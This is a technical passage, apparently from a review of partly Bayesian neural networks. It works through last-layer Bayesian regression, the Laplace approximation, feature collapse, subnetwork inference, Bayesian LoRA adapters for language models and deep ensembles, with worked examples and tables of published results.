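Suppose the features are (1, x), the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and the training data are the points (0, 1) and (1, 2). Then ΦᵀΦ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Adding the identity matrix gives rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and inverting the result gives V, with rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Since ΦᵀY = (3, 2), the posterior mean is m = (0.8, 0.6). Least squares would fit the data exactly with the line 1 + x, but the prior pulls both weights towards zero.

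| | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the label | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Variance from uncertainty about w | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Variance of the label | 3.0 | 5.6 |

The covariance between the two labels is 3.0, so their correlation is 3.0/√(3.0 × 5.6), or about 0.73. These numbers define a full joint prediction, a two-dimensional Gaussian. The labels are conditionally independent given w, because fixing w leaves only their separate noise terms, which have zero covariance, so the entire 3.0 comes from uncertainty about the shared w.

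Suppose the label at x = 2 is 4, which is 2 above its predicted mean. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on this label raises the mean at x = 3 by (3.0/3.0) × 2, to 4.6, and cuts the variance there from 5.6 to 5.6 − 3.0²/3.0 = 2.6. Refitting the regression on all three points gives the same mean and variance. Drawing new weights for each input would leave the prediction at x = 3 unchanged by this label and, if the shared-weight model is right, raise the expected negative log-likelihood of the two labels by 0.38.

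All of this is exact only if the features are known in advance. But the network learned them from the same training data, which the posterior over w does not account for.

### Confidence far from the data

In classification the posterior over w is no longer Gaussian, so one usually applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that this can fix an extreme form of overconfidence. Earlier work had proved that the confidence of an ordinary ReLU classifier tends to 100% as one multiplies almost any input by larger and larger numbers. This happens because the network eventually becomes linear along such a path, so the score it feeds into the final sigmoid keeps growing.

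With a Gaussian over w, with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score is itself Gaussian, with mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. A standard approximation to the averaged probability is sigmoid(z), where

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far from the data, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to the distance. Their ratio therefore levels off, and the confidence in the limit is at most

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ)),

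where λ is the smallest variance that Σ has in any direction. The result applies to two-class problems with fixed ReLU features, under the approximation above, and λ must be positive. The Gaussian does not have to be a Bayesian posterior. Since z always has the same sign as μᵀφ, the approximation also leaves the predicted class unchanged.

The bound can be weak. With λ = 1, it is 0.83 for ‖μ‖ = 1 but exceeds 0.999999 for ‖μ‖ = 10. It is also the same at every input, near the training data or far from it, because |μᵀφ| is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and φᵀΣφ is at least λ‖φ‖². The theorem therefore rules out complete certainty but doesn't guarantee that the classifier is unsure about unfamiliar inputs.

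The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. On noise images multiplied by 100, the average confidence of ordinary two-class networks was between 98.8% and 100%. The last-layer Laplace approximation lowered it to between 50.6% and 67.5%, where 50% is ideal. With ten classes the results were mixed. For a network trained on photographs of everyday objects, confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. For one trained on handwritten digits, it stayed at 99.9%, while a Laplace approximation over all layers lowered it to 55.6%. Noise is also a favourable test for the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly to make predictions on noise images uncertain.

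Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute the remaining problem to the finite number of features. With finitely many features, the variance of the score grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the score itself. They add infinitely many ReLU features through a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that one can use without listing the features. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance, and predictions far from the data approach maximal uncertainty.

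### Feature collapse

The last layer receives only the features of an input. If two inputs have the same features, the model gives them the same prediction with the same uncertainty, however different the inputs are. Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones.

If the worked example used the features (1, max(x, 0)) instead of (1, x), the features at the training inputs 0 and 1 would stay the same, and so would V and m. Every negative input would have the features (1, 0), the same as the training input 0. The prediction at x = −100 would therefore have mean 0.8 and variance 1.4. With the original features, its variance is about 6,041.

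Ordinary training does little to prevent this because, as Ober and Rasmussen point out, it does not favour features that are useful for estimating uncertainty away from the data. They tried instead to train the features by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior on w. They also tried making the noise variance random, which turns the prediction into a Student's t-distribution, with heavier tails than a Gaussian. In that case θ includes both w and the noise variance, because the labels are not independent given w alone.

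They tested these variants on nine small tabular datasets, first with ordinary test sets and then with test inputs from a region removed from the training data. The naval dataset gave the most extreme results. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of networks with two hidden layers.

| Model | Ordinary test set | Test inputs in a gap |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network, nothing random | −5.70 | 61.22 |
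| MAP features, random last layer | −6.65 | 41.73 |
| Features trained by marginal likelihood | −8.58 | 12,294.53 |
| The same, with random noise variance | −8.61 | 5.84 |
| The same, with a separately tuned prior | −7.96 | 2.29 |

The third model was nearly the best on the ordinary test set and by far the worst in the gap. The features have thousands of adjustable parameters, so maximising the marginal likelihood can overfit and push the estimated noise variance towards zero. The model then makes wrong predictions with almost no uncertainty. Treating the noise variance as random limited this problem. The good results also depended on a long search for settings such as the learning rate and the prior variance. When Ober and Rasmussen used sensible default values instead, every two-layer model did significantly worse on at least one dataset.

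### Variational last layers

The exact marginal likelihood is awkward for large datasets because it doesn't split into a sum over training examples. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace it with a lower bound that does. They approximate the posterior over w by a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, and train m, S and the features together. For N training examples, the quantity to maximise is

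(1/N) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | m, xₜ) − φₜᵀSφₜ / (2s²)] − (1/N) KL,

where p(yₜ | m, xₜ) is the Gaussian likelihood with w set to m, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximate posterior from the prior. The second term appears because a random w has a larger expected squared error than its mean, by exactly φᵀSφ. No step needs sampling. The bound is exact when the Gaussian is the true posterior. In the worked example, N times the bound is −3.34, which is also the logarithm of the marginal likelihood.

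A similar bound exists for classification, but it is looser. Harrison and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the negative log-likelihood was 0.183 for an ordinary network, 0.176 for a variational last layer added to frozen features, and 0.160 when the features and the variational last layer were trained together. On CIFAR-100 the frozen version did better, scoring 0.831 against 0.913 for joint training. A deep ensemble beat both versions on both datasets but took several times the computation.

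These experiments also showed that the last-layer Laplace approximation can be poorly calibrated. Its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was only 1.0% on CIFAR-10 but 21.0% on CIFAR-100, about twice that of the ordinary network. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, found the same pattern, with errors of 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.3% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy hardly changed in either study, so the problem was in the predicted probabilities.

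Regression results for variational last layers vary a good deal between papers. On a dataset of building energy efficiency, Harrison and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood of 1.37, while Thompson and colleagues report 0.70 (lower is better). Thompson and colleagues still ranked the method last of eight across their datasets, with deep ensembles first. The two papers used different networks and noise models, and Ober and Rasmussen's finding about tuning suggests that such choices matter as much as the method.

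A decision task shows more clearly how the uncertainty is useful. In the wheel bandit, a program is given a random point in a disc and picks one of five actions. One action always gives a moderate reward, and each of the others gives a high reward only in its own small region. The program uses Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the posterior and takes the best action under those weights. If the posterior is too narrow, the program settles on the safe action and never finds the high rewards. In the hardest version, the ordinary neural linear model scored 52.6 and the variational last layer 24.4, on a scale where lower is better and acting at random scores 100.

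### How much uncertainty do the features hide?

A network with a random last layer treats its features as certain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 review, counts this among the method's main limitations. Two papers from the same 2026 conference reach opposite conclusions about how much this limitation matters.

Both start from a linearised network. A small change in the parameters changes the output by approximately the gradient times the change. The gradient with respect to the last-layer weights is φ(x), and the gradient with respect to all earlier parameters is a much longer list, g(x). Bayesian linear regression on φ(x) and g(x) together approximately accounts for uncertainty about the features, but the combined list is usually too long for the exact calculation.

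*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk et al., 2026) reduces this computation by approximating g(x) as Aφ(x), where the matrix A is fitted by least squares on the training inputs. The calculation then becomes the last-layer formula with the prior covariance I replaced by I + AᵀA. This replacement never makes a predictive variance smaller. If the earlier layers in the worked example have one parameter, whose gradient is x, the prior variance of the slope rises from 1 to 2, and the label variance at x = 3 rises from 5.6 to about 7.4.

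The correction cut the score in the hardest wheel bandit from 55.8 to 21.8. In a test where a model trained on red wines had to use its uncertainty to tell them from white wines, the correction raised the score from 0.88 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. Variational last layers came close on both tests (24.4 and 0.95) without explicitly modeling the earlier layers. The corrected model is still a last-layer model with a wider prior, so it also has the problem of feature collapse, where inputs with equal features get equal predictions.

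*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compares regression on φ(x) alone with regression on the full gradient and finds no practical difference. The theory covers networks with random, untrained weights, in the limit where the width and the dataset grow in proportion. The marginal likelihood was higher for the full gradient only when there were far more data points than units in a layer, and in the experiments this advantage disappeared after training. Neither version was consistently better on nine tabular datasets or on image classification. On film reviews, using GPT-2, the full-gradient version scored 0.842 and the last-layer version 0.823 at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, a gap within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 gigabytes of memory instead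 of 71.

The prior may explain part of the disagreement. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' correction works only by widening the prior on the last layer, so it should help less when the plain model's prior is already wide enough. The tasks also differ, and a narrow posterior hurts exploration in a bandit much more than it hurts performance on a fixed test set. Neither result shows how close a last-layer model comes to the exact posterior of the whole network, because a linearised network is itself an approximation.

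### Predictions that are not Gaussian

With fixed noise variance, a random last layer always gives a Gaussian prediction in regression. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) show how predictions can be non-Gaussian while the calculation stays exact. They let the inner weights take any of J fixed settings, each with its own prior probability, and keep a Gaussian prior on the last layer. Each setting gives its own features and hence its own Gaussian prediction. The posterior predictive distribution is a mixture of these J Gaussians, each weighted in proportion to its setting's prior probability times its marginal likelihood.

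Suppose the two candidate feature maps are (1, x) and (1, |x|), each with prior probability ½. They agree on all non-negative inputs, so the worked example's data fit both equally well, and both keep weight ½. At x = −3 the first predicts a mean of −1.0 and the second a mean of 2.6. Thousands more training points, with inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs 0.8 + 0.6x plus noise, would shrink each component's variance to nearly the noise variance, leaving separate peaks at −1.0 and 2.6. A network with either feature map frozen would predict only one of these peaks. All inputs share the same draw of the inner weights, so conditional independence holds for the mixture as well.

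Fisher and Marzouk used 200,000 random settings of the inner weights of networks with one hidden layer. With ten input components, up to 98% of the settings contributed noticeably to the prediction. With more components and about as many training points as hidden units, often only one setting did. Even in that case, settings they constructed to fit the training data equally well gave several distinct peaks. The predictive variance of the constructed mixtures did not shrink as the network, the input and the dataset grew in proportion. They acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill in the space between the peaks, but a single Gaussian around one good setting would still be too narrow.

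Thompson and colleagues get non-Gaussian predictions by moving the random weights from the output layer to the last hidden layer, which has ReLU units. The output layer is fixed. They describe the random output η by its characteristic function, the average of exp(itη) for every real number t, which determines the whole distribution. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, so they can compute one for each unit's contribution, multiply them, and recover the exact distribution of the output with a Fourier transform.

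The difference shows in the tails, for example in a model of the size of French motor insurance claims, most of which are small and a few very large. For accident-prone drivers, an approximation that keeps only the mean and variance of the output underestimated the fitted model's probability of a claim above €80,000 by a factor of about 10⁸. So did an average over 1,000 sampled networks, and sampling matched the exact answer only with 10¹¹ draws. On held-out claims, the new method's negative log-likelihood was lower than that of a variational last layer by a median of 0.115 per claim. The method computes the output distribution for one input at a time. The model also defines a joint prediction for several inputs, because their labels share the random weights, but computing it would need a further extension or sampling.

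## Random weights in a chosen part of a trained network

Any subset θ_S of a network's parameters can be random, not just the last layer, while the remaining parameters θ_F are fixed.

Two-stage training begins with an ordinary MAP network. The parameters outside the subset keep their trained values, and HMC, the Laplace approximation or SWAG then infers a posterior over the subset alone:

p(θ_S | D, θ_F) ∝ p(θ_S) × ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ_S, θ_F).

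Joint training instead picks the subset in advance and learns θ_F and the distribution over θ_S together. With mean-field variational inference, optimizing a single objective adjusts θ_F along with the mean and spread of each parameter in θ_S.

Either way, the labels are conditionally independent given θ_S if all test inputs share each draw.

The straight-line example from the previous section shows what we lose by fixing parameters. Its full posterior has variance 0.4 for the intercept and 0.6 for the slope. Suppose we fix one of the two at its MAP value and infer the other. The table gives the predictive variance due to uncertainty about the weights.

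| Random weights | x = −3 | x = 0 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept and slope | 7.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Slope only | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Intercept only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At x = 3, a random slope gives almost the same answer as the full posterior, but at x = 0 it leaves no uncertainty. If a new label of 4 arrives at x = 0, the full posterior raises the mean there from 0.8 to about 1.7. The slope has no effect at x = 0, so the slope-only model keeps predicting 0.8 however many such labels arrive, unless the intercept is retrained.

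### The subset as an approximation to the full posterior

In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021) argue that a small, well-chosen subset of the weights is enough for an accurate posterior predictive distribution. The weights of a trained network can move in many directions without changing its predictions, so a few weights may account for most of the useful uncertainty. Using a small subset also makes a better posterior approximation feasible. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix over all 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, would need about 500 terabytes of memory. For 42,438 weights, or 0.38% of the network, it needs about 7 gigabytes.

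Daxberger and colleagues train a MAP network, select the subset, fit a Laplace approximation with full covariance to it, and predict with a linearised version of the network. Ideally, they would select the subset by comparing its predictive distribution with the full network's, but this is intractable, so they compare the two distributions over weights instead. They cannot use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the subset model puts all its probability on a single value of each fixed weight, so they use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on average squared distances. If the weights are treated as independent during selection, the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance is the sum of the posterior variances of the fixed weights, so the best subset of a given size contains the weights with the largest variances. In the straight-line example, this rule selects the slope.

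A weight can have a large variance but hardly affect the network's function. When Daxberger and colleagues estimated the variances with a simplified Laplace approximation, the rule picked such weights, which belonged to ReLU units that were inactive on the training data. The data carry no information about these weights, so their posterior is as wide as the prior. The SWAG estimate avoided this problem because it excludes weights whose training gradient is zero.

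They also widen the prior on the subset to make up for the missing randomness, multiplying its variance by the total number of weights divided by the number of random ones. In the straight-line example, this doubles the slope's prior variance and raises the variance at x = 3 from 4.5 to 6.0, above the full posterior's 4.6.

On one-dimensional data with two separate clusters of inputs, a chosen subset of the weights kept more of the full network's uncertainty between the clusters than either a random last layer or an independent Gaussian over all 2,600 weights. Two tests with ResNet-18 measured how well predictions hold up when the images change. On rotated handwritten digits, the subset gave a better likelihood than an ensemble of five networks and nearly every other baseline. On everyday photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions, it had the best likelihood at every level of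 corruption, although ensembles and SWAG were more accurate. Random subsets of the same size did substantially worse on both image tests.

These results are better evidence that the method works than that it approximates the full posterior. Nobody can compute the full-covariance posterior for ResNet-18, so the method has been compared with a full posterior only on small networks.

### The subset as a model in its own right

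Sharma and colleagues argue that one should judge a partly random network by its own predictions, not by how closely it approximates the full posterior predictive distribution. They examine three usual reasons for making every parameter random. The first is that a prior can express beliefs about the problem, but in practice people pick priors over weights for convenience. The second is that averaging over many functions that fit the data improves uncertainty estimates, but a partly random network does this too. The third is that Bayesian updating is coherent, but this argument requires an accurate posterior, and they find that even the HMC chains of Izmailov and colleagues disagree with each other on unfamiliar images.

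The argument about updating also counts against partly random networks. With exact inference, a subset model updates coherently only if θ_F is already right, which it is not in the slope-only model.

Their experiments compare fully and partly random networks under four kinds of inference. The simplest experiment fits a network with two hidden layers to about 50 data points with one input. They trained a MAP network, then ran HMC over either all the weights or only those of the first hidden layer, with the same widened prior as Daxberger and colleagues. Both versions were suitably uncertain in the gap between groups of data points, and the first-layer version trained about seven times faster.

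With mean-field variational inference on about 1,000 points, the fully random network stayed too confident in the gap. A network in which only the output layer was random did better, showing much more uncertainty there with 1/200 as many random parameters. The fully random network can represent this uncertainty, so its failure comes from the solution that training finds.

They then varied the amount of randomness on tabular regression datasets, using a small network and eight HMC chains. Starting from a MAP network, they gradually increased the number of random parameters, beginning with those largest in absolute value. On ordinary test sets, performance improved and then levelled off. For a harder test, they sorted the data by one input feature and held out the middle tenth. Performance on these gaps improved at first, then worsened as more parameters were made random. Since the network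 was small enough for HMC to sample well, the prior is a more likely cause of the decline than poor sampling.

Sharma and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on clean and corrupted photographs. Under the Laplace approximation, a network with only its input and output layers random had a slightly lower negative log-likelihood than a fully random network, with 900 times fewer random parameters. Both used the same form of covariance, so the improvement did not come from a richer approximation. Choosing the random weights by Daxberger and colleagues' rule, with full covariance and more random parameters, did worse than making the input and output layers random.

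Under SWAG, the fully random network beat the deterministic one, especially on heavily corrupted images. But a network with random weights only in the input layer and the first block of layers consistently beat both. The fully random network also needed 11 times as much memory.

The last experiment trained a larger, 28-layer network with mean-field variational inference. The results are averages over three runs, with five parameter draws per prediction.

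| Random part | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100 negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.61% | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| Everything | 94.69% | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.59% | 0.168 | 0.834 |

The fully random network was worse than the deterministic one on every measure, despite having twice as many trainable parameters. Every partly random network had a lower negative log-likelihood than the fully random one, even though Sharma and colleagues used settings that others had tuned for the deterministic and fully random networks. Only the network with a random last block and output layer clearly improved on the deterministic one.

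The best subset was the input and output layers for Laplace, the early layers for SWAG, and the late layers for variational inference. The experiments therefore show that good subsets exist but give no rule for finding one. They also evaluate predictions one label at a time, so they do not show which network makes better joint predictions.

### Sampling some weights while optimising the rest

A common form of joint training alternates between drawing a new value of θ_S with a sampler and updating θ_F by gradient steps computed with the current draw. This does not sample the joint posterior, because θ_F is optimised rather than sampled, and it differs from ordinary MAP training because θ_S keeps changing instead of converging to one value.

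Linhard and Filippone prove that the scheme targets a type-II MAP estimate. Let Z(θ_F) be the marginal likelihood, here averaged over the prior on the random parameters:

Z(θ_F) = ∫ p(D | θ_F, θ_S) p(θ_S) dθ_S.

The optimiser then seeks the maximum of

log Z(θ_F) − ‖θ_F − μ‖² / (2τ²),

where μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian prior on the fixed parameters. An ordinary MAP estimate maximises over θ_F and θ_S together, whereas a type-II estimate first averages over θ_S. The scheme works because the gradient of log Z equals the gradient of log p(D | θ_F, θ_S) averaged over the posterior of θ_S at the current θ_F. Each draw from the sampler therefore gives a noisy estimate of the right gradient.

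A tiny network shows the difference between maximising over all the weights and averaging over the random ones first. Let y = aw + ε, where a is deterministic, w is random with a standard normal prior, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. Suppose we observe only y = 2 and put no penalty on a. The joint density of y and w has no maximum over a and w, because we can always increase a and shrink w, which keeps the fit the same and makes w more probable. If we average over w first, y is Gaussian with variance a² + 1, and the observation is most probable when a² + 1 = 4, so a = √3. The posterior of w then has mean 0.87 and variance 0.25, so aw has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75.

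The prior width τ determines how far the non-random parameters can move from their prior means. As τ shrinks to zero, these parameters freeze at their prior means, and as τ grows, the estimate becomes type-II maximum likelihood. On a dataset of concrete strength, the root-mean-square error was 0.997 with these parameters frozen at zero and 0.291 with a very large τ.

Ober and Rasmussen's last-layer networks are a special case in which θ_S is the last layer and the features are trained by marginal likelihood. Those networks could overfit severely, and the same can happen here whenever thousands of fixed parameters are chosen to maximise log Z.

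The step sizes matter as well. Whenever θ_F moves, the posterior that the sampler should be drawing from moves too, and the sampler lags behind. Linhard and Filippone work this out for a target that is a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean θ_F. If the optimiser moves θ_F by Gη per step and the sampler has step size h, the lag after t steps is

(Gη/h) × (1 − (1 − h)ᵗ).

With G = 1 and both the optimiser's step size η and the sampler's step size h equal to 0.01, the mean of the sampler's distribution lags by one standard deviation. Cutting both to 0.001 doesn't help, because the ratio η/h stays the same. With h = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, the lag is only 0.01 standard deviations. Making the optimiser's step size shrink faster than the sampler's fixes the problem.

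In this example θ_F moves in one direction at constant speed. This is a worst case, because a real optimiser slows down as it approaches a maximum if its steps shrink. The proof also assumes that the sampler's noise does not affect the optimiser's path, but in practice each gradient uses the sampler's current draw.

A single chain may also miss some peaks of the posterior over θ_S. Feynman–Kac training (Zhao et al., 2024) addresses this by maintaining a population of weighted draws throughout the optimisation and periodically resampling it.

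### How much the choice of subset matters

Linhard and Filippone also propose a way to learn the subset before using labels. Each parameter's prior has its own standard deviation. Training adjusts these standard deviations so that the functions the network produces under the prior resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. A penalty pushes many of them towards zero, and parameters whose standard deviation falls below a cutoff become fixed. On eight tabular datasets, this left between 39% and 53% of the parameters random.

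They compared the learned subset with a random subset of the same size, a fully random network, a random first layer, and a version of Daxberger and colleagues' method with 10% of the parameters random. The first two columns below show the average rank by negative log-likelihood, from 1 (best) to 5, over four classification and four regression datasets. The last column shows the negative log-likelihood on a regression dataset about wine quality.

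| Random part | Rank, classification | Rank, regression | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subset | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.21 |
| Random subset of the same size | 1.88 | 3.00 | 3.31 |
| Everything | 2.63 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| First layer | 2.88 | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| Subset with the largest variances | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.34 |

The learned subset had no clear advantage over the random one. With just four datasets per task, the only statistically significant difference was between the random subset and the variance-based one in classification. The average ranks also don't show that the fully random network was far better than all the others on the wine dataset.

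The random subset's success seems to contradict Daxberger and colleagues, who found that random selection was much worse. The subset sizes may explain this, since a random half of a network almost certainly includes useful weights in every layer, but a random 0.38% may not. The tasks also matter, because the tabular models had Gaussian or categorical likelihoods, which already give the prediction a reasonable shape. On the two-peaked target, the random weights had to create the shape, and moving the learned randomness to other layers raised the error by up to two orders of magnitude.

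Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, select whole units instead of individual weights. They train a network, score each hidden unit by the sum of its squared incoming weights and bias, and make the highest-scoring units random. Their prior gives successive units ever smaller variances, so it fits an ordering by importance. They try three designs:

- the mixed design makes the top units of every layer random, along with the weights that connect them;
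- the output design makes only some last-layer weights random;
- the separate design adds the output of a small fully random network to that of the trained one.

One simulation trained a network with 2,701 parameters on 100 noisy observations of a sine curve. With 46 random parameters, the mixed design covered the true curve about as often as the fully random network did, while the other two designs covered it slightly less often. The separate design, with 13 random parameters, had the lowest negative log-likelihood on new labels, at 548 per thousand test points compared with 572 for the fully random network. So the design closest to the full posterior did not predict best. The separate design also produced about six times as many effectively independent samples per second as the fully random network, while the mixed design was no faster.

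In predicting the age of abalone shells, full randomness gave the best predictive distribution and the separate design was overconfident. On CIFAR-10, the trained network without randomness had a negative log-likelihood of 1.30, compared with 2.09 for the fully random one. The partly random versions ranged from 1.34 to 1.96, so randomness made the likelihood worse in every case. Sampling took about 26,000 seconds for the full network and 475 for the output design.

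Carter and Sell cite another comparison of selection strategies, by Andrade and Sato (2025), as evidence that a partly random network can predict better than a fully Bayesian one.

### Random adapters in language models

Language models have made partial randomness a practical necessity, because nobody can infer a posterior over billions of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. It freezes each selected weight matrix W₀ and learns a small update:

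W = W₀ + BA,

where A has r rows and B has r columns. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Bayesian LoRA makes A, B or both random.

It also lessens a weakness of two-stage training, in which the data that fixed θ_F serve again to infer θ_S. Here W₀ comes from earlier training on other text, so the fine-tuning data enter mainly through the adapter. The methods differ in what they make random:

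- Laplace-LoRA fine-tunes the adapter as usual and then fits a Gaussian around the result.
- BLoB learns an independent Gaussian for each entry of A during fine-tuning and keeps B fixed.
- ScalaBL places a vector of r random numbers between B and A, so each adapted matrix has 8 random numbers when r = 8.
- TFB (training-free Bayesianisation) adds noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest noise level that keeps the likelihood on a reference dataset almost unchanged.

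TFB's noise level comes from a tolerance that the user sets, not from Bayes' rule, so TFB is an approximate predictive model only loosely connected to a posterior. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead makes both factors random and gives them a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian.

In *BaLoRA* (2026), only A is random, and the mean output of an adapted layer equals that of ordinary LoRA. One can therefore merge the average update into W₀ and predict with no extra computation, but the merged network has a single parameter setting and so zero disagreement. BaLoRA's noise also depends partly on the input, as does that of C-LoRA, a comparison method in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026). In both methods, as in Dabrowski and Pagendam's, θ no longer describes a single rule for all inputs.

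*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on the same tasks. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on a set of four-choice school science questions for two sizes of the language model Qwen3. Methods that average predictions used ten draws or ten adapters.

| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.96 | 1.97 |
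| Ordinary fine-tuning with temperature scaling | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 2.53 | 1.42 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| BLoB | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| ScalaBL | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| TFB | 2.03 | 1.23 |

Guessing uniformly among four answers scores 1.39, so the ordinary fine-tuned models were worse than uniform guessing by this measure. They answered 60% and 78% of the questions correctly but were far too confident when wrong. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out questions, corrected most of this overconfidence without any random weights. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that it is the simpler choice for anyone who mainly wants calibrated answers. On a commonsense reasoning task, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores when training data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. Most of the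 Bayesian methods also need ten passes through the network per prediction.

Temperature scaling changes only marginal predictions, and its disagreement is always zero. Active learning, in which a model picks the examples for people to label next, can use disagreement. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on a task of matching plotted curves to formulas. Each method started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly requested ten more. The Bayesian methods chose examples with high disagreement, and the others chose those with the highest entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better likelihood than the non-Bayesian ones, and ScalaBL did especially well. But each method both picked the examples and trained on them, so better training on small datasets may account for part of the gain. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL's few random dimensions act as a useful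 constraint. Outside language models, Allec and Ziatdinov (2025) applied partly random networks to active learning on the properties of materials and chemicals.

Results also depend on the prior's width, which most methods fix in advance or tune after fine-tuning. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, estimate it before fine-tuning from the fact that all training labels share one draw of the adapter. If every entry of A and B has prior variance σ², each entry of BA is a sum of r products and has variance rσ⁴, which they call θ. For a task with two answers, let the residual be the label (0 or 1) minus the probability that the pretrained model gave to answer 1. For two different examples n and m,

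E[residualₙ × residualₘ] ≈ θ ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩,

where gₙ is the gradient of the model's output for example n with respect to the update. The label noise cancels because it is independent between examples, and only the effect of the shared draw remains. Least squares over all pairs then gives θ.

The coins from the first section show why pairs are necessary. Each residual is +½ or −½ for both coins, so one flip is not enough to tell them apart. For the one-sided coin, the product of the residuals from two flips is always ¼, which is the variance of its bias, while for the fair coin the product averages zero.

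In simulations with a known prior, the average estimate of σ was within 4% of the truth for regression and 6% for classification. Individual estimates varied by 11–17%, since each task provides only one draw. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on four text classification tasks and fitted a Laplace approximation. Their prior gave a lower negative log-likelihood than the MAP adapter in all 46 runs. It also beat a prior chosen by marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 training examples. Estimating σ took at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning took 30 to 40 minutes. Choosing the prior on held-out data gave a still lower negative log-likelihood, by 0.03 to 0.09, but adding temperature scaling to their method removed nearly all of this gap with at least 256 training examples.

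In theory, at a fixed LoRA scaling setting, the best prior precision 1/σ² should fall in proportion to 1/√r as r increases. In the experiments it fell roughly as 1/r, and the estimated prior did worse as r grew. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the linearised network they use for prediction. Under the prior, A and B vary together, and their product has variance σ⁴. The linearised network includes only the separate effect of each factor, so its variance grows as σ². The estimated prior therefore suits the model as defined but not the approximation used for prediction.

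## Deep ensembles compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Most of the methods covered so far spread randomness around one trained solution, so they miss the posterior's other peaks. In a deep ensemble, each member is a single parameter setting with no randomness around it, but different members can end up at different peaks.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the standard recipe. Each member outputs a probability distribution over labels and trains on a proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. Examples are the negative log-likelihood and the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Each member starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole training set in its own random order. Training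 each member on a resampled set instead gave worse results, probably because such a set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The paper recommends five members by default. Optionally, each member also trains on inputs shifted slightly in a direction that raises its loss, which smooths its predictions.

In regression, each member outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's prediction is an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians. If two members predict means of 1 and 3, each with variance 1, the mixture has mean 2 and variance 2. Half of that variance is the members' estimate of the label noise, and half comes from the difference between their means.

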